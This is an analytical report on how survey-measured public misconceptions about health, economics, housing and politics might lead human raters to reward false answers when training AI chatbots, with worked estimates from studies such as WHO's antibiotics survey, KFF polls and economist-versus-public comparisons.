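Schooling reduces some errors much more than others. People with more education generally do better on textbook science and believe fewer conspiracy theories, although neither link is strong. Most of that research comes from rich countries. *The sociodemographic correlates of conspiracism* tested whether American patterns held elsewhere by comparing beliefs in 11 conspiracy theories with traits such as education among 26,416 people in 20 countries. *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge* identifies the quality of a country's democracy, along with personal knowledge, as a protection against such beliefs.

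A high level of schooling seems to add little to people's knowledge of slow global trends. Gapminder's *Sustainable Development Misconception Study 2020* (2020) put 18 three-choice questions to people in Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland, which all have well-educated populations. Most people got between one and four right, while random guessing would average six. HuffPost India (2016) reported that India's last place in 2016 came from an online sample that was better educated and richer than the average Indian. Neither result compares graduates with other people in the same country, so schooling may still help a little. But most people learn about the Earth's orbit in class and about poverty abroad from the news. Those who did learn about poverty at school may remember figures that are now out of date.

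Education can widen disagreement about politically charged facts. American surveys have generally found that acceptance of human-caused climate change rises with education among Democrats, but little or not at all among Republicans. Graduates should therefore be less likely than the general public to believe in a secret world government, but they may be no better informed about global child mortality. They may also still split by party over climate change.

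### Partisan gaps and paid answers

Supporters of rival parties often answer the same factual question differently. US unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, while the Republican Ronald Reagan was president. In a 1988 survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said that unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested how much of this kind of gap reflects belief. They surveyed nationally representative samples of Americans in 2004 and 2008, when the Republican George W. Bush was president. Each survey asked five questions on subjects such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with time limits to discourage looking up the answers. They offered a randomly chosen group $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. They called an error congenial if it flattered the respondent's own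 party and uncongenial if it did the opposite. They measured partisan bias as the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones.

Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial errors, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment cut the bias to 6.1 points. In 2008, another group was not paid but was told that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. That year, the bias was 9.9 points in the control group, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message. These estimates are imprecise. The overall drop of 5.4 points with payment has a standard error of 2.6, so the true effect could be far smaller or nearly twice as large.

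Payment raised the share of correct answers only from 32.3% to 36.5%. It removed about half of the partisan slant but left most of the errors, as one would expect if many people did not know the figures. In the groups without incentives, partisans who knew more about politics gave more correct answers, but their errors leaned further towards their own party. With incentives, that lean disappeared. Incentives had about half as much effect when the question mentioned President Bush, but that difference could be due to chance.

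Bullock and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they paid for correct answers, and Prior and colleagues describe its findings as broadly consistent with their own. But across 44 American studies, payments, appeals for honesty and similar techniques reduce partisan differences by only about a quarter on average, and payments alone by about a third.

Researchers disagree about what the paid experiments show. Some respondents may know the right answer but give a wrong one to support their side. Others may not know and guess from their loyalties. For example, a Democrat who dislikes a Republican president may assume that unemployment is high. Payment could make the first group more honest and the second think harder, so a smaller partisan gap doesn't show which group changed. Bullock and Lenz's review *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019) concludes that partisan differences often do not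 reflect sincere, considered beliefs, but that their cause is hard to establish.

Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, are more sceptical, calling the evidence that people answer insincerely on divisive political matters limited and ambiguous. They argue that people use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that hardly change. More recently, Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that the political scientist Matthew Graham found evidence that the partisan gap in views of the economy after the 2024 election may reflect real differences in judgment.

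A rater who picks a falsehood to show support for their party produces the same preference data as one who believes it. The reason for the choice matters when a developer tries to fix the problem. Asking raters to be accurate may discourage partisan answers and hasty guesses, but it gives sincere believers no reason to change their answers.

### Questions a survey cannot score

Pollsters can count errors only when they have reliable correct answers. Ipsos' *Perils of perception, prejudice, and conspiracy theories* (2023) gave the richest 1%'s share of American wealth as 21%, and a year later Ipsos gave it as 35%. A guess of 40% would have been nearly double the first figure but close to the second. The 21% figure looks more like the top 1%'s share of income, but economists also disagree about the share of wealth, because few countries record what people own and researchers have to infer large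 fortunes from tax returns and surveys. Still, the average American guess of 60% in 2024 is too high by any mainstream estimate.

The effect of social media on false beliefs is contested, so pollsters cannot say whether people who blame it are right. When Ipsos asked people in 2024 why the public so often gets facts about their country wrong, 45% blamed social media, ranging from 29% in Peru to 60% in Great Britain. Ipsos also found that heavier social media users were more likely to believe that elites are deliberately replacing the population with immigrants. That could be because social media misleads people, or because people drawn to such ideas spend more time there. Experiments that change what people see online have often produced small or mixed effects.

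Whether the death penalty deters murder raises a similar problem. American states that execute people differ in many other ways from those that don't, and executions are too rare for their effect to stand out from ordinary swings in the murder rate. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions from much the same figures. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that leans towards deterrence, they are not demonstrably wrong unless the answer calls deterrence proven.

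Some survey questions are too vague to have a correct answer. The University of Cambridge reported that 44% of Trump voters, and around a third of people in countries such as Britain and France, thought their government was "hiding the truth" about immigration. One respondent might have meant an organised plot and another a delayed statistical release.

### From the public to the rater pool

People who take online surveys may resemble raters more closely than they resemble the public. Ipsos warns that its 2024 samples in countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. This skew is a flaw in a national survey but helps here, because companies also recruit raters online and many raters have degrees. A sample can still be too small to show whether a majority holds a belief. Ipsos puts the margin of error at about 3.5 points for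 1,000 people and 5 points for 500. Those margins matter most near an even split. In the invented example about the seasons, a difference of two points there was enough to change the trained model noticeably.

Indian respondents gave more accurate answers in 2024 than in earlier surveys, probably in large part because the samples were different. In 2016, 500 Indians surveyed online guessed on average that more than a third of the country would be Muslim by 2020. In 2024, Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,000 Indian respondents face to face, and the average guess for the current Muslim share was 14%, almost exactly right. The share who thought murder had risen since 2000 also fell, from 60% in the 2017 online survey to 39% in 2024. The question about Muslims had changed, and some opinions may have too. But if the samples explain much of the difference, the older, less accurate online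 results may be the better guide to Indian raters.

Adjusting for education can reverse the prediction of which answer raters will reward. If 55% of a country's adults hold a misconception, and a graduate's odds of holding it are a third lower than the average adult's, about 45% of graduates hold it. If raters follow their beliefs 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, a pool that matched the public would choose the false answer in 54% of comparisons, and a pool of graduates would choose it in 46%. Surveys that don't report results by education within each country therefore can't show which answer a pool of graduates would reward.

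In most of these surveys, people also answer questions about their own country, whereas raters judge answers about any place. Ipsos can show what Filipinos believe about prisoners in the Philippines, but not how a rater in Manila would judge an answer about prisons in Texas. That rater may have no opinion about Texas prisons and may choose whichever answer sounds more confident.

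## Surveys of false health beliefs

Health surveys are easier to apply to ratings of AI answers than questions about the respondent's own country, because someone who thinks antibiotics cure the flu will think so wherever the patient lives. Chatbots also get many health questions. KFF (2026), an American health research and polling organisation, found that 20% of US adults used AI for health information at least weekly in May 2026, up from 13% two years earlier.

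### Antibiotics for colds and flu

Antibiotics kill bacteria and do nothing to the viruses that cause colds and flu. The World Health Organization surveyed 9,772 people in 12 countries and found that 64% thought antibiotics could treat both illnesses (WHO, 2015). The figure was 80% in Sudan, 75% in India and 44% in Nigeria. The 1,023 Indian respondents were surveyed online, so they are probably fairly similar to Indian raters.

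Most Indian graduates would probably still hold this belief. Under the assumptions used in the earlier example about graduates, the share would be about 67%, and the false answer would win about 63% of comparisons.

WHO's figures are more than ten years old, but the belief has persisted. ContagionLive (2025), an infectious disease news site, describes a review of 227 studies from 98 countries in which fewer than half of people understood that antibiotics don't work against viral illnesses. The reviewers saw no improvement in a decade. But in the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys, the share of people who knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses rose from 36% in 2009 to 43% in 2016, according to ECDC, the EU's disease control agency. By 2022 it had reached about half.

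The wording of an answer may affect whether raters spot a mistake in it. The European Commission (2018) reported that 66% of Europeans knew antibiotics don't work against colds, but only 43% knew they don't work against viruses. Many people had evidently learned that antibiotics don't treat colds without learning why. A rater like that would reject an answer recommending antibiotics for a cold, but might accept one recommending them for a viral sore throat.

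Raters who don't know which answer is right also affect the results, because they usually have to pick one anyway. *Knowledge, attitudes and behaviors on antimicrobial resistance among general public* (2023) surveyed 8,221 people in 14 capital cities outside the EU, including Ankara, Tbilisi and Tashkent, using the Eurobarometer's questions. Half thought antibiotics worked against colds, 36% knew they didn't, and 14% had no opinion. If those with no opinion picked at random between a true and a false answer, and the others followed their beliefs 90% of the time, the false answer would win about 56% of comparisons.

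American raters would probably favour the truth, though narrowly. In KFF's *Data Note* on antibiotic resistance, 30% of men thought antibiotics could cure viral infections and 34% said they didn't know enough to say. That leaves about 36% who knew that antibiotics can't, and by the same arithmetic the false answer would win about 48% of comparisons. More women (54%) gave the right answer. A developer could therefore get opposite results from American and Indian raters on the same pair of answers.

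A related misconception is even more common outside the United States. Antibiotic resistance means that bacteria become resistant to the drugs, and these bacteria can infect anyone. But in WHO's survey, 76% of respondents, and 86% in Vietnam, thought it means that a person's body becomes resistant. The belief is much rarer in France, where Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina (2025), in *Antibiotic Resistance*, found it in just over a quarter of adults.

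Raters could easily miss this mistake because it often accompanies good advice. For example, a chatbot might tell a user to avoid unnecessary antibiotics so that their body doesn't get used to them. The advice is sound, but a rater who shares the misconception wouldn't notice that the explanation is wrong. The explanation matters because it suggests that only people who take antibiotics often are at risk, which 44% of WHO's respondents believed.

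None of these surveys covers the Philippines, Bangladesh or Kenya, so any estimate for raters there is a guess from other countries' figures.

### Vaccines and autism

Far more Americans have heard that vaccines cause autism than believe it. KFF asked 2,480 adults in May 2026 about the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccines have been proven to cause autism. Two thirds had heard it, but 4% called it definitely true and 22% probably true. Another 39% said it was probably false and 33% definitely false.

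If raters with these views followed them 90% of the time, the false answer would win about 32% of comparisons. Even if everyone who said "probably false" picked at random, while everyone who said "probably true" still followed that belief 90% of the time, the false answer would win only about 47%.

Few groups of Americans have anything close to a majority who believe the autism claim. KFF found that 57% of parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine thought the claim was definitely or probably true, but these parents are only about a fifth of all parents. Among adults who use AI for health advice every week, 35% thought so, compared with 20% of those who never do. The link between AI use and belief remained after KFF adjusted for age, education and party, but even a rater pool made up of weekly users would mostly reject the claim.

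Confidence in vaccines is falling from a high level. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Study finds declining perception of safety of Covid-19, flu, and MMR vaccines* reports that 83% of US adults considered the MMR vaccine safe, down from 88% in 2022. In KFF's polls, the share who thought COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus rose from 20% in 2023 to 27% in 2026.

Most people in other countries trust vaccines too. In the 2018 Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey of more than 140,000 people in over 140 countries, 79% agreed that vaccines were safe and 7% disagreed. Agreement was among the highest in Bangladesh, home to several of OpenAI's early raters, while a third of people in France disagreed. The question was about vaccine safety in general, so the answers are only a rough guide to how many people believe vaccines cause autism.

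Activists, journalists and fact-checkers draw attention to vaccine myths, so a developer is likely to think of writing instructions about them. Nobody campaigns for treating flu with antibiotics, so a rater who believes in it may never have heard anyone disagree, and a developer may not realise that the subject needs a rule. A little-discussed false belief that most raters hold is therefore a greater risk than a widely publicised one that a quarter of them lean towards.

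### Cold air and sugar

Folk beliefs about colds and children are common, but pollsters have measured them less carefully. The Mott Poll's *Preventing Colds in Children* (2019), a national American survey, found that many parents still try to prevent colds by following folklore, such as keeping a child with wet hair indoors. Half of the parents surveyed had given their child vitamins or supplements to prevent colds, though there is no evidence that these work. Some parents may keep a wet-haired child indoors just for comfort, so this practice is an imperfect measure of belief.

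Classifying the belief about cold weather also takes care. Nobody catches a cold without a virus, and a doctor interviewed by CBS News said that wet hair doesn't make people more susceptible to one. It is less settled whether chilling can help an infection develop. In a British experiment from 2005, volunteers who put their feet in cold water reported more cold symptoms over the following days than a control group, but the researchers did not test them for viruses. An answer is therefore clearly wrong only if it says that cold air alone causes colds.

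In 1995 Wolraich and colleagues combined 23 trials in which neither the children nor the people assessing them knew who had eaten sugar, and found that sugar had no effect on behaviour or attention. Yet when Macdonald and colleagues tested Americans online in 2017, 59% of the general public agreed that children are less attentive after sugary snacks and drinks, as did 50% of educators and 39% of people who had taken many neuroscience courses. The question was about attention, so the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive could be somewhat more or less common.

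Parents can be especially sure that sugar makes children hyperactive because they think they have seen it happen. Hoover and Milich (1994) gave boys a sugar-free drink and told some of the mothers that it contained sugar. Those mothers rated their sons as more hyperactive than the other mothers did. A rater with memories like these may see no need to check the claim, and may find the correct answer out of touch with real children.

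The table applies the four conditions from the first section to these beliefs.

| Belief | Do nearly half hold it? | Are they sure enough not to check? | Is the truth unwelcome or odd? | Are rating guidelines likely to be silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics treat colds and flu | Yes in India; probably not in the US | Mixed; many Americans admit they don't know | Yes, to someone who wants medicine | Yes |
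| The body becomes resistant to antibiotics | Yes in WHO's 12 countries overall; no in France | Probably | Slightly odd | Yes |
| Sugar makes children hyperactive | Probably in the US, though less so among graduates | Yes, especially parents | Yes | Yes |
| Cold air or wet hair causes colds | Possibly; good figures are lacking | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| MMR vaccines cause autism | No | No; only 4% are certain | Not to most people | Less likely |

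The belief about sugar passes most clearly for American raters, and the two about antibiotics pass in countries such as India and Vietnam. The last three columns are partly guesswork, because the surveys didn't cover whether people would check an answer, and companies rarely publish their full guidelines. As indirect evidence on checking, KFF's poll found that 37% of Americans who get health information from social media rarely or never verify it with another online source. Paid raters have more reason to check but may have less time.

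### Judging answers without a belief to go on

Lay raters have no misconception to apply to most medical questions because they have never thought about the subject. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how people judge answers to such questions in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025).

The researchers took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians marked each AI answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" for accuracy. By their ratings, 56% of the AI answers counted as highly accurate and 44% as low in accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 online participants each read ten questions and one answer per question, without knowing the answer's source. The answers came from a set of 30 doctors' replies, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate ones.

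| Participants' judgment | Doctors' replies | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' replies, and none of those differences was statistically significant. The accurate AI answers scored slightly higher than the inaccurate ones on every measure. A rater who compared an accurate answer with an inaccurate one might prefer whichever seemed valid, and pick at random if both or neither did. If the two judgments are independent, the percentages in the table imply that the accurate answer would win about 54% of these comparisons. That lead could easily disappear if the inaccurate answer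 were longer or friendlier. However, the participants never compared two answers to the same question, and doing so might have helped them notice errors.

The study may also overstate how readily people accept medical falsehoods. An answer could count as inaccurate with three verdicts of "maybe" and one "yes", so some answers in that group were merely doubtful. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues later compared physicians who knew the source with six others who didn't. Those who knew rated the AI answers lower than the doctors' replies, while the others' ratings showed no significant difference in accuracy. Some answers labelled inaccurate may therefore have been more accurate than the label suggests.

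The doctors' replies were also a weak standard of comparison. Participants found them harder to understand than either kind of AI answer, and some were hurried and full of typos. Today's models make fewer medical mistakes than GPT-3 did. But participants had trouble spotting mistakes because they lacked medical knowledge, and a mistake in an otherwise excellent answer may be even harder for a lay rater to catch.

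### When official sources change or disagree

Telling raters to check medical claims against an official source works for those about antibiotics and viruses, on which health agencies agree. It works less well when official advice is changing.

Doctors have long told patients to finish every course of antibiotics. In WHO's 2015 survey, stopping when one feels better counted as a mistake, and in the survey of 14 capitals, finishing the course as directed counted as the correct answer. But trials have since shown that shorter courses work as well as longer ones for several common infections. HealthDay's *Adults hold outdated beliefs about antibiotics* (2026) reports on a study of 1,475 American adults, 88% of whom thought it was always important to finish the course. A rater who rewards this belief is following advice that many official pages gave for decades. Stopping early is still dangerous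 with some infections, such as tuberculosis, and patients should ask their doctor before doing so.

In November 2025, American raters faced an open conflict between authorities over whether vaccines cause autism. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed its web page to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, because studies had not ruled out a link. No study can rule out every possible effect, but large studies can rule out any effect large enough to matter in practice. For instance, a Danish study of about 657,000 children found no higher risk of autism among those who had received the MMR vaccine. The American Medical Association responded that decades of studies show no link, and the American Academy of Pediatrics asked the CDC to remove the false information.

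A rule to trust the CDC could then have made ratings worse. Most Americans reject the autism claim, so a rater who relied on memory would probably have preferred the correct answer, while a conscientious rater who checked the CDC's site would have found a reason to mark it down. Preference data usually doesn't record which source a rater consulted or when, so a developer would struggle to find the affected ratings.

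The change seems to have had little effect on public belief. In KFF's polls, 25% of adults thought the autism claim was definitely or probably true in April 2025, and 26% did in May 2026, a difference well within the margin of error. If the CDC's new text affected ratings, it probably did so more through instructions to follow the agency than by changing raters' own beliefs.

Raters may also ignore such instructions if they distrust the agency. In January 2026, fewer than half of US adults were confident in federal health agencies' recommendations on childhood vaccines, according to *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust* (Hamel and Kearney, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* asked 1,006 adults, days after the website changed, whose advice on vaccine safety they would accept if the AMA and the CDC disagreed. The AMA led by 35% to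 16%, and about half chose neither. Only people aged 18 to 29 preferred the CDC, by 24% to 19%. Raters are often young, but a poll of this size includes too few people in their twenties for a five-point gap to be reliable.

Officials can also make claims that go beyond the evidence without formally changing their guidance. In September 2025 the Trump administration warned that taking Tylenol, a brand of the painkiller paracetamol, during pregnancy can cause autism. KFF began polling a day later and found that 77% of adults had heard the claim. Only 4% called it definitely true and 35% definitely false, so most people were unsure. Unsure raters are the most likely to defer to whichever source their guidelines name. Guidelines would be safer if they listed several independent medical bodies and required raters to flag an answer when those bodies disagree.

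### What physicians can and cannot correct

Developers can avoid much of this by having physicians judge medical answers. For example, 262 physicians with experience of practising across 60 countries wrote the criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test containing 5,000 health conversations. An AI grader checks a chatbot's answer in each conversation against the criteria written for it. A physician is very unlikely to write a criterion that rewards recommending antibiotics for flu, so the test should expose a model that repeats this belief because lay raters rewarded it.

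But HealthBench measures finished answers, and a good score doesn't show who supplied the ratings used in training. Lay raters still see medical questions. Contractors on Google's products, for example, aren't allowed to skip a medical prompt because they lack the expertise. Health claims also turn up in conversations that nobody would send to a physician for rating. A parent planning a birthday party may read that too much cake will make the children hyperactive.

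Physicians' habits can also differ from the evidence. American researchers estimated in 2016 that at least 30% of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospitals were unnecessary, many for respiratory illnesses caused by viruses. Most of those doctors presumably knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses, but prescribed them because they were unsure of the diagnosis or because the patient expected a prescription. A physician who rates answers with the same caution might still prefer one that offers antibiotics "just in case". A panel's ratings may also depend on when its members trained if advice has since changed, as it has on how long a course of antibiotics should last.

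## Surveys comparing economists with the public

Health pollsters can check most answers against settled medical evidence. Questions about trade, wages or prices less often have an agreed answer, so researchers compare the public's views with those of economists. A gap between the two groups suggests a misconception but doesn't prove one, because economists may share a bias, and the two groups may interpret a question differently or want different things.

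### The 1996 survey and Caplan's four biases

The best-known comparison is the *Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy* (1996), by the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation (now KFF) and Harvard University. Interviewers telephoned 1,510 American adults and 250 economists with doctorates and asked both groups many of the same questions.

| Claim | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
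| Oil companies' pursuit of profit, more than supply and demand, explains the recent rise in gasoline prices | 73% | 8% |
| Companies sending jobs overseas are a major reason the economy isn't doing better | 68% | 6% |
| Too much foreign aid is a major reason | 66% | 1% |
| Technology displacing workers is a major reason | 46% | 2% |
| Trade agreements have cost the US jobs | 54% | 5% |
| Most new jobs are low-paying | 79% | 32% |
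| Inadequate education and job training is a major reason | 64% | 67% |

In *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2007) sorts the ways the public's views differ from economists' into four biases. He defines anti-market bias as a tendency to underestimate the benefits of markets, and the gasoline question is the standard example. Anti-foreign bias is a tendency to underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners, as in the answers on trade and foreign aid. People with make-work bias underestimate the benefits of saving labour, so they tend to see a machine that replaces workers as a pure loss. Pessimistic bias is a tendency to exaggerate economic problems and overlook past progress.

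The gasoline question comes closest to a plain misconception. Economists accept that oil companies want profit, but the companies wanted it just as much in years when prices fell, so greed alone can't explain a price rise.

A few of the questions had exact answers. The average guess for the unemployment rate was 20.6%, but the true rate was under 6%. Much of that error could be hedging, because the square-root rule used earlier for uncertain percentages turns 5.5% into about 19%. Hedging can't explain the average guess that major corporations make a 47% profit. Under the same rule, the true margin would have to be about 43%, and large American companies typically kept less than a tenth of their sales as profit. Some respondents may have been thinking of a shop's markup. Still, someone who thinks nearly half of every price is profit will find it natural to blame profits when prices rise.

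More schooling narrows the gaps but doesn't close them. Caplan's *Straight Talk About Economic Literacy* reports that disagreement with economists was 77% of the average among the most educated respondents and 133% among the least educated. *What Makes People Think like Economists* (Caplan, 2001) estimates that 22.6% of otherwise average members of the public accepted supply and demand as the explanation for gasoline prices, compared with 30.6% of those with postgraduate education. By the earlier arithmetic, a pool of raters like those with postgraduate education would still choose the answer blaming oil companies in about 66% of comparisons. The estimate was lower, at 17.9%, for people who feared losing their jobs, which may be relevant to raters who work from one short project to the next.

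### Are the economists biased?

Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, tested whether economists disagree with the public because they earn well and rarely lose their jobs, and so mistake what suits them for what is true. He concluded that this does not fully explain the disagreement. In the 2001 analysis, richer members of the public did not think more like economists once education and other traits were held constant. Conservatives were closer to economists on nine questions and further away on seven, so economists did not lean consistently to one political side. These tests cover only the traits that interviewers asked about, so they can't rule out the influence of habits that economists learn in training, such as adding up gains and losses without asking who gains and who loses.

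*Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, objects to Caplan calling these errors biases. It argues that if people are simply ignorant of economics, their mistakes are correlated errors, not biases. People share the errors either way, so the label makes no difference to preference data. It does affect the remedy, since ignorance should respond to explanation.

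The wording is a more serious problem, because no statistic settles whether something is a "major reason" that the economy "is not doing better than it is". Some of the 68% of the public who chose "major" for jobs going overseas may have been thinking of one closed factory and its town, while the economists were thinking of national output. Blendon (1997), in *Bridging the Gap between the Public's and Economists' Views of the Economy*, likewise found that people's own economic experience gave them a different picture from official statistics. The economists were also divided on some questions. For example, 42% of them said that the average worker's wages had fallen behind the cost of living over 20 years, as did 71% of the public.

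Economists have also revised some of the views behind these answers. Research since 2013 has found that competition from Chinese imports eliminated many jobs in some American towns, and that fewer people moved away to find work than economists had expected. A chatbot answer that nearly dismissed job losses, as the economists surveyed in 1996 did, would now be out of date.

### What happens when people hear the experts' view

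Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, compared the answers of 41 economists at leading universities with those of representative samples of about 1,000 American households, surveyed between late 2011 and late 2012, on 19 policy questions. The share agreeing with a statement differed by 35 percentage points on average between the two groups. The gap was still 30 points when the researchers included, among the public, only Democrats with at least moderate trust in markets, who resembled the economists politically.

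| Statement | Public agreeing | Economists agreeing | Economists uncertain or with no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to predict stock prices | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| NAFTA, the 1994 North American trade agreement, left Americans better off on average | 46% | 95% | 5% |
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel standards for cars | 23% | 93% | 5% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 76% | 11% | 31% |
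| Chief executives are overpaid | 67% | 39% | 52% |
| School vouchers would leave most students better off | 56% | 51% | 43% |

The economists are near consensus on only the top three statements. The last two are open questions, and "overpaid" is partly a moral judgment. "Buy American" falls in between, because most rejected the claim but nearly a third took no side.

The size of the gap between economists and the public doesn't reliably predict which answer raters would reward. The two groups differ by 45 points on stock prices, yet most of the public agrees with the economists. Under the assumptions used for the health surveys, the correct answer would win about 60% of comparisons on stock prices and about 53% on NAFTA. Of the three near-consensus statements, only the one about the carbon tax would win less than half of comparisons, at about 34%.

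People who prefer fuel standards to a carbon tax may still understand the economics. When Sapienza and Zingales asked how fuel standards would affect car prices, 70% correctly expected them to rise. Only 17% of those who preferred standards said they would switch to the tax if the government promised to offset it with cuts in other taxes. When asked why they wouldn't, 51% said they didn't trust the government to return the money. Economists tend to assume it would. A rater with the same distrust could mark down an accurate answer about carbon taxes without holding any false belief about how they work.

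The two groups also seem to read questions differently. Among economists, 92% agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, the figures were 46% and 43%. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that economists took the first question literally, while most people answered both as if asked whether the stimulus was a good idea.

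Telling people what economists think did little to bring them into agreement. For three questions, a new sample first heard that nearly all economic experts agreed on the answer. Support for the carbon tax statement rose from 23% to 26%, and for the NAFTA statement from 46% to 51%, but both increases could be due to chance. Agreement that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55% to 42%. A developer that adds "economists agree" to its rating guidelines is therefore unlikely to persuade raters, though paid raters might still apply the rule.

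Question format may matter more. In this survey, 54% agreed that market factors were the main cause of changes in gasoline prices, whereas in 1996 only 22% chose supply and demand over oil companies' profits. Some of the gap may come from the fifteen years between the surveys and the different gasoline prices, but people also tend to agree with a statement when they are offered no alternative. A rater choosing between two answers is in much the same position as the 1996 respondents, who had the tempting explanation as one of their options.

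### Inflation, tariffs and rent control

The Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* describes a repeat of the comparison about a decade later, using ten newer statements. The experts came from the same Chicago panel, and the 100 members of the public came from Prolific, a site where AI researchers also recruit raters. The average gap was 25 points, and it was no smaller for people who said they knew a lot about economics.

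One of the widest gaps was over "greedflation", the claim that dominant companies' use of their market power was a significant factor in high US inflation. Among those who gave an opinion, 66% of the public and 12% of the experts agreed. Half of the 100 people in the public sample had no opinion, so about 33 agreed and 17 disagreed. If those with no opinion chose between answers at random, the answer blaming corporate greed would win about 56% of comparisons, with a wide margin of error.

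Whether that answer is wrong depends on its wording. Economists at the International Monetary Fund calculated in 2023 that rising profits accounted for 45% of the euro area's inflation since the start of 2022. That figure shows where the money went but doesn't explain why companies were able to charge more. An answer that reports the figure this way is accurate, but one that says companies caused inflation by becoming greedier makes the claim that most of the panel rejected. The widest gap was over a law against price gouging, which was favoured by 80% of the public with an opinion and 7% of the experts. Respondents were asked whether the law would serve the economy well, so their answers mix a prediction with a judgment about what matters.

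People outside the United States also consider some price increases unfair. In 1990, Robert Shiller and colleagues asked people in Moscow and New York whether flower sellers could fairly raise their prices on a holiday when demand was high. About two thirds in each city said no. They could all have objected even if they knew that demand pushes up prices.

Beliefs about interest rates are easier to test because they concern only what will happen. Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, asked 6,500 US households and 1,500 experts to predict how events such as a rise in interest rates would affect inflation and unemployment. On average, households expected higher rates to raise inflation, while experts expected them to lower it. Many households seemed to be thinking of businesses passing on their borrowing costs, while experts seemed to be thinking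 of people spending less. Despite these averages, predictions varied widely within both groups, even on the direction of the effects.

Stefanie Stantcheva, an economist at Harvard, found a related misunderstanding in American surveys published in 2024. People who got raises during inflation rarely saw them as a response to rising prices and usually credited their own performance. A rater who thinks this way might accept an answer that assumes wages stay fixed while prices rise. Such an answer exaggerates the harm from inflation, although wages often do lag behind prices.

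The public can be right about a politically charged subject such as tariffs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in April 2025, 73% of Americans expected new tariffs on nearly all imports to raise the prices of everyday goods, as most economists did. Raters would therefore probably reject a denial of this, but the older result on "Buy American" rules suggests that they might still accept a promise of more factory jobs.

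About 70% of Germans favoured rent control, with more support among those who considered it fair, according to research cited in *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija, 2024). In one of the same team's American surveys, over 85% of respondents favoured it. When leading US economists were asked in 2024 whether a cap on rents in large apartment buildings would make middle-income Americans better off, only 2% agreed and 74% disagreed. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the public surveys measured support for rent control, while the economists were asked about its effects. A tenant may accept that caps discourage building and still want one because it protects people from losing their homes.

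### A worked case: does new housing raise rents?

Nall and colleagues surveyed adults in American cities and suburbs about housing. Their first two surveys had roughly 2,500 to 3,000 respondents, according to *When 1 + 1 = Zero* (2022), a summary by California YIMBY, which campaigns for more building. The researchers asked people to imagine that cheaper construction methods had added 10% more homes to their region, and to predict how the prices and rents of existing homes would change. Elmendorf says in Grossmann's podcast *Can housing policy overcome lousy folk economic thinking* (2026) that about 40% expected a rise, 30% a fall and 30% no change.

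People did better on other markets. At least half gave the economists' answer about grain, plumbers' wages and imported goods, and 85% knew that a shortage of new cars makes used cars more expensive. Used-car prices had recently jumped for that reason. Few people have seen a region's housing supply grow quickly, though many have watched expensive apartments being built in neighbourhoods where rents were already rising.

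The evidence depends on the size of the area. Studies of whole regions find that more homes lower rents. After Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser building across much of the city, rents were an estimated 20–30% lower than in a comparison built from other cities. In Germany, a 1% increase in the number of new homes built lowered average rents by about 0.2%. Economists disagree about a separate question, which is how much building restrictions explain why prices have grown faster in some cities than in others. *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, a talk published by the Hoover Institution, states one dissenting view in its title.

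The effect on rents is less certain within a few streets of a new building. Elmendorf points out that renters can easily choose another neighbourhood, so a small area's rents need not fall when it gains homes. Most studies find that new buildings don't raise nearby rents, and some find a modest fall. A few find increases in run-down areas that new buildings made more attractive.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a large apartment block planned for their street will push up their rent. One answer is yes, because the new apartments will be expensive, nearby landlords will see what they can charge, and developers build for profit and not for people like the tenant. The other is that the building probably won't raise the rent and may slightly lower it, because the people who move in will leave older homes empty for others, though the rent could still go up if more people want to live in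 the city.

The second answer is better supported, but the first may appeal more to a lay rater because it favours tenants, identifies someone to blame and matches what people see on their own streets. Blame is also the more stable part of public opinion. People who blamed developers and landlords for high prices in one survey tended to blame them again months later. In an experiment that Nall and colleagues describe, emphasising developers' profits cut support for new housing by 20 percentage points, although the experiment didn't measure beliefs about rents.

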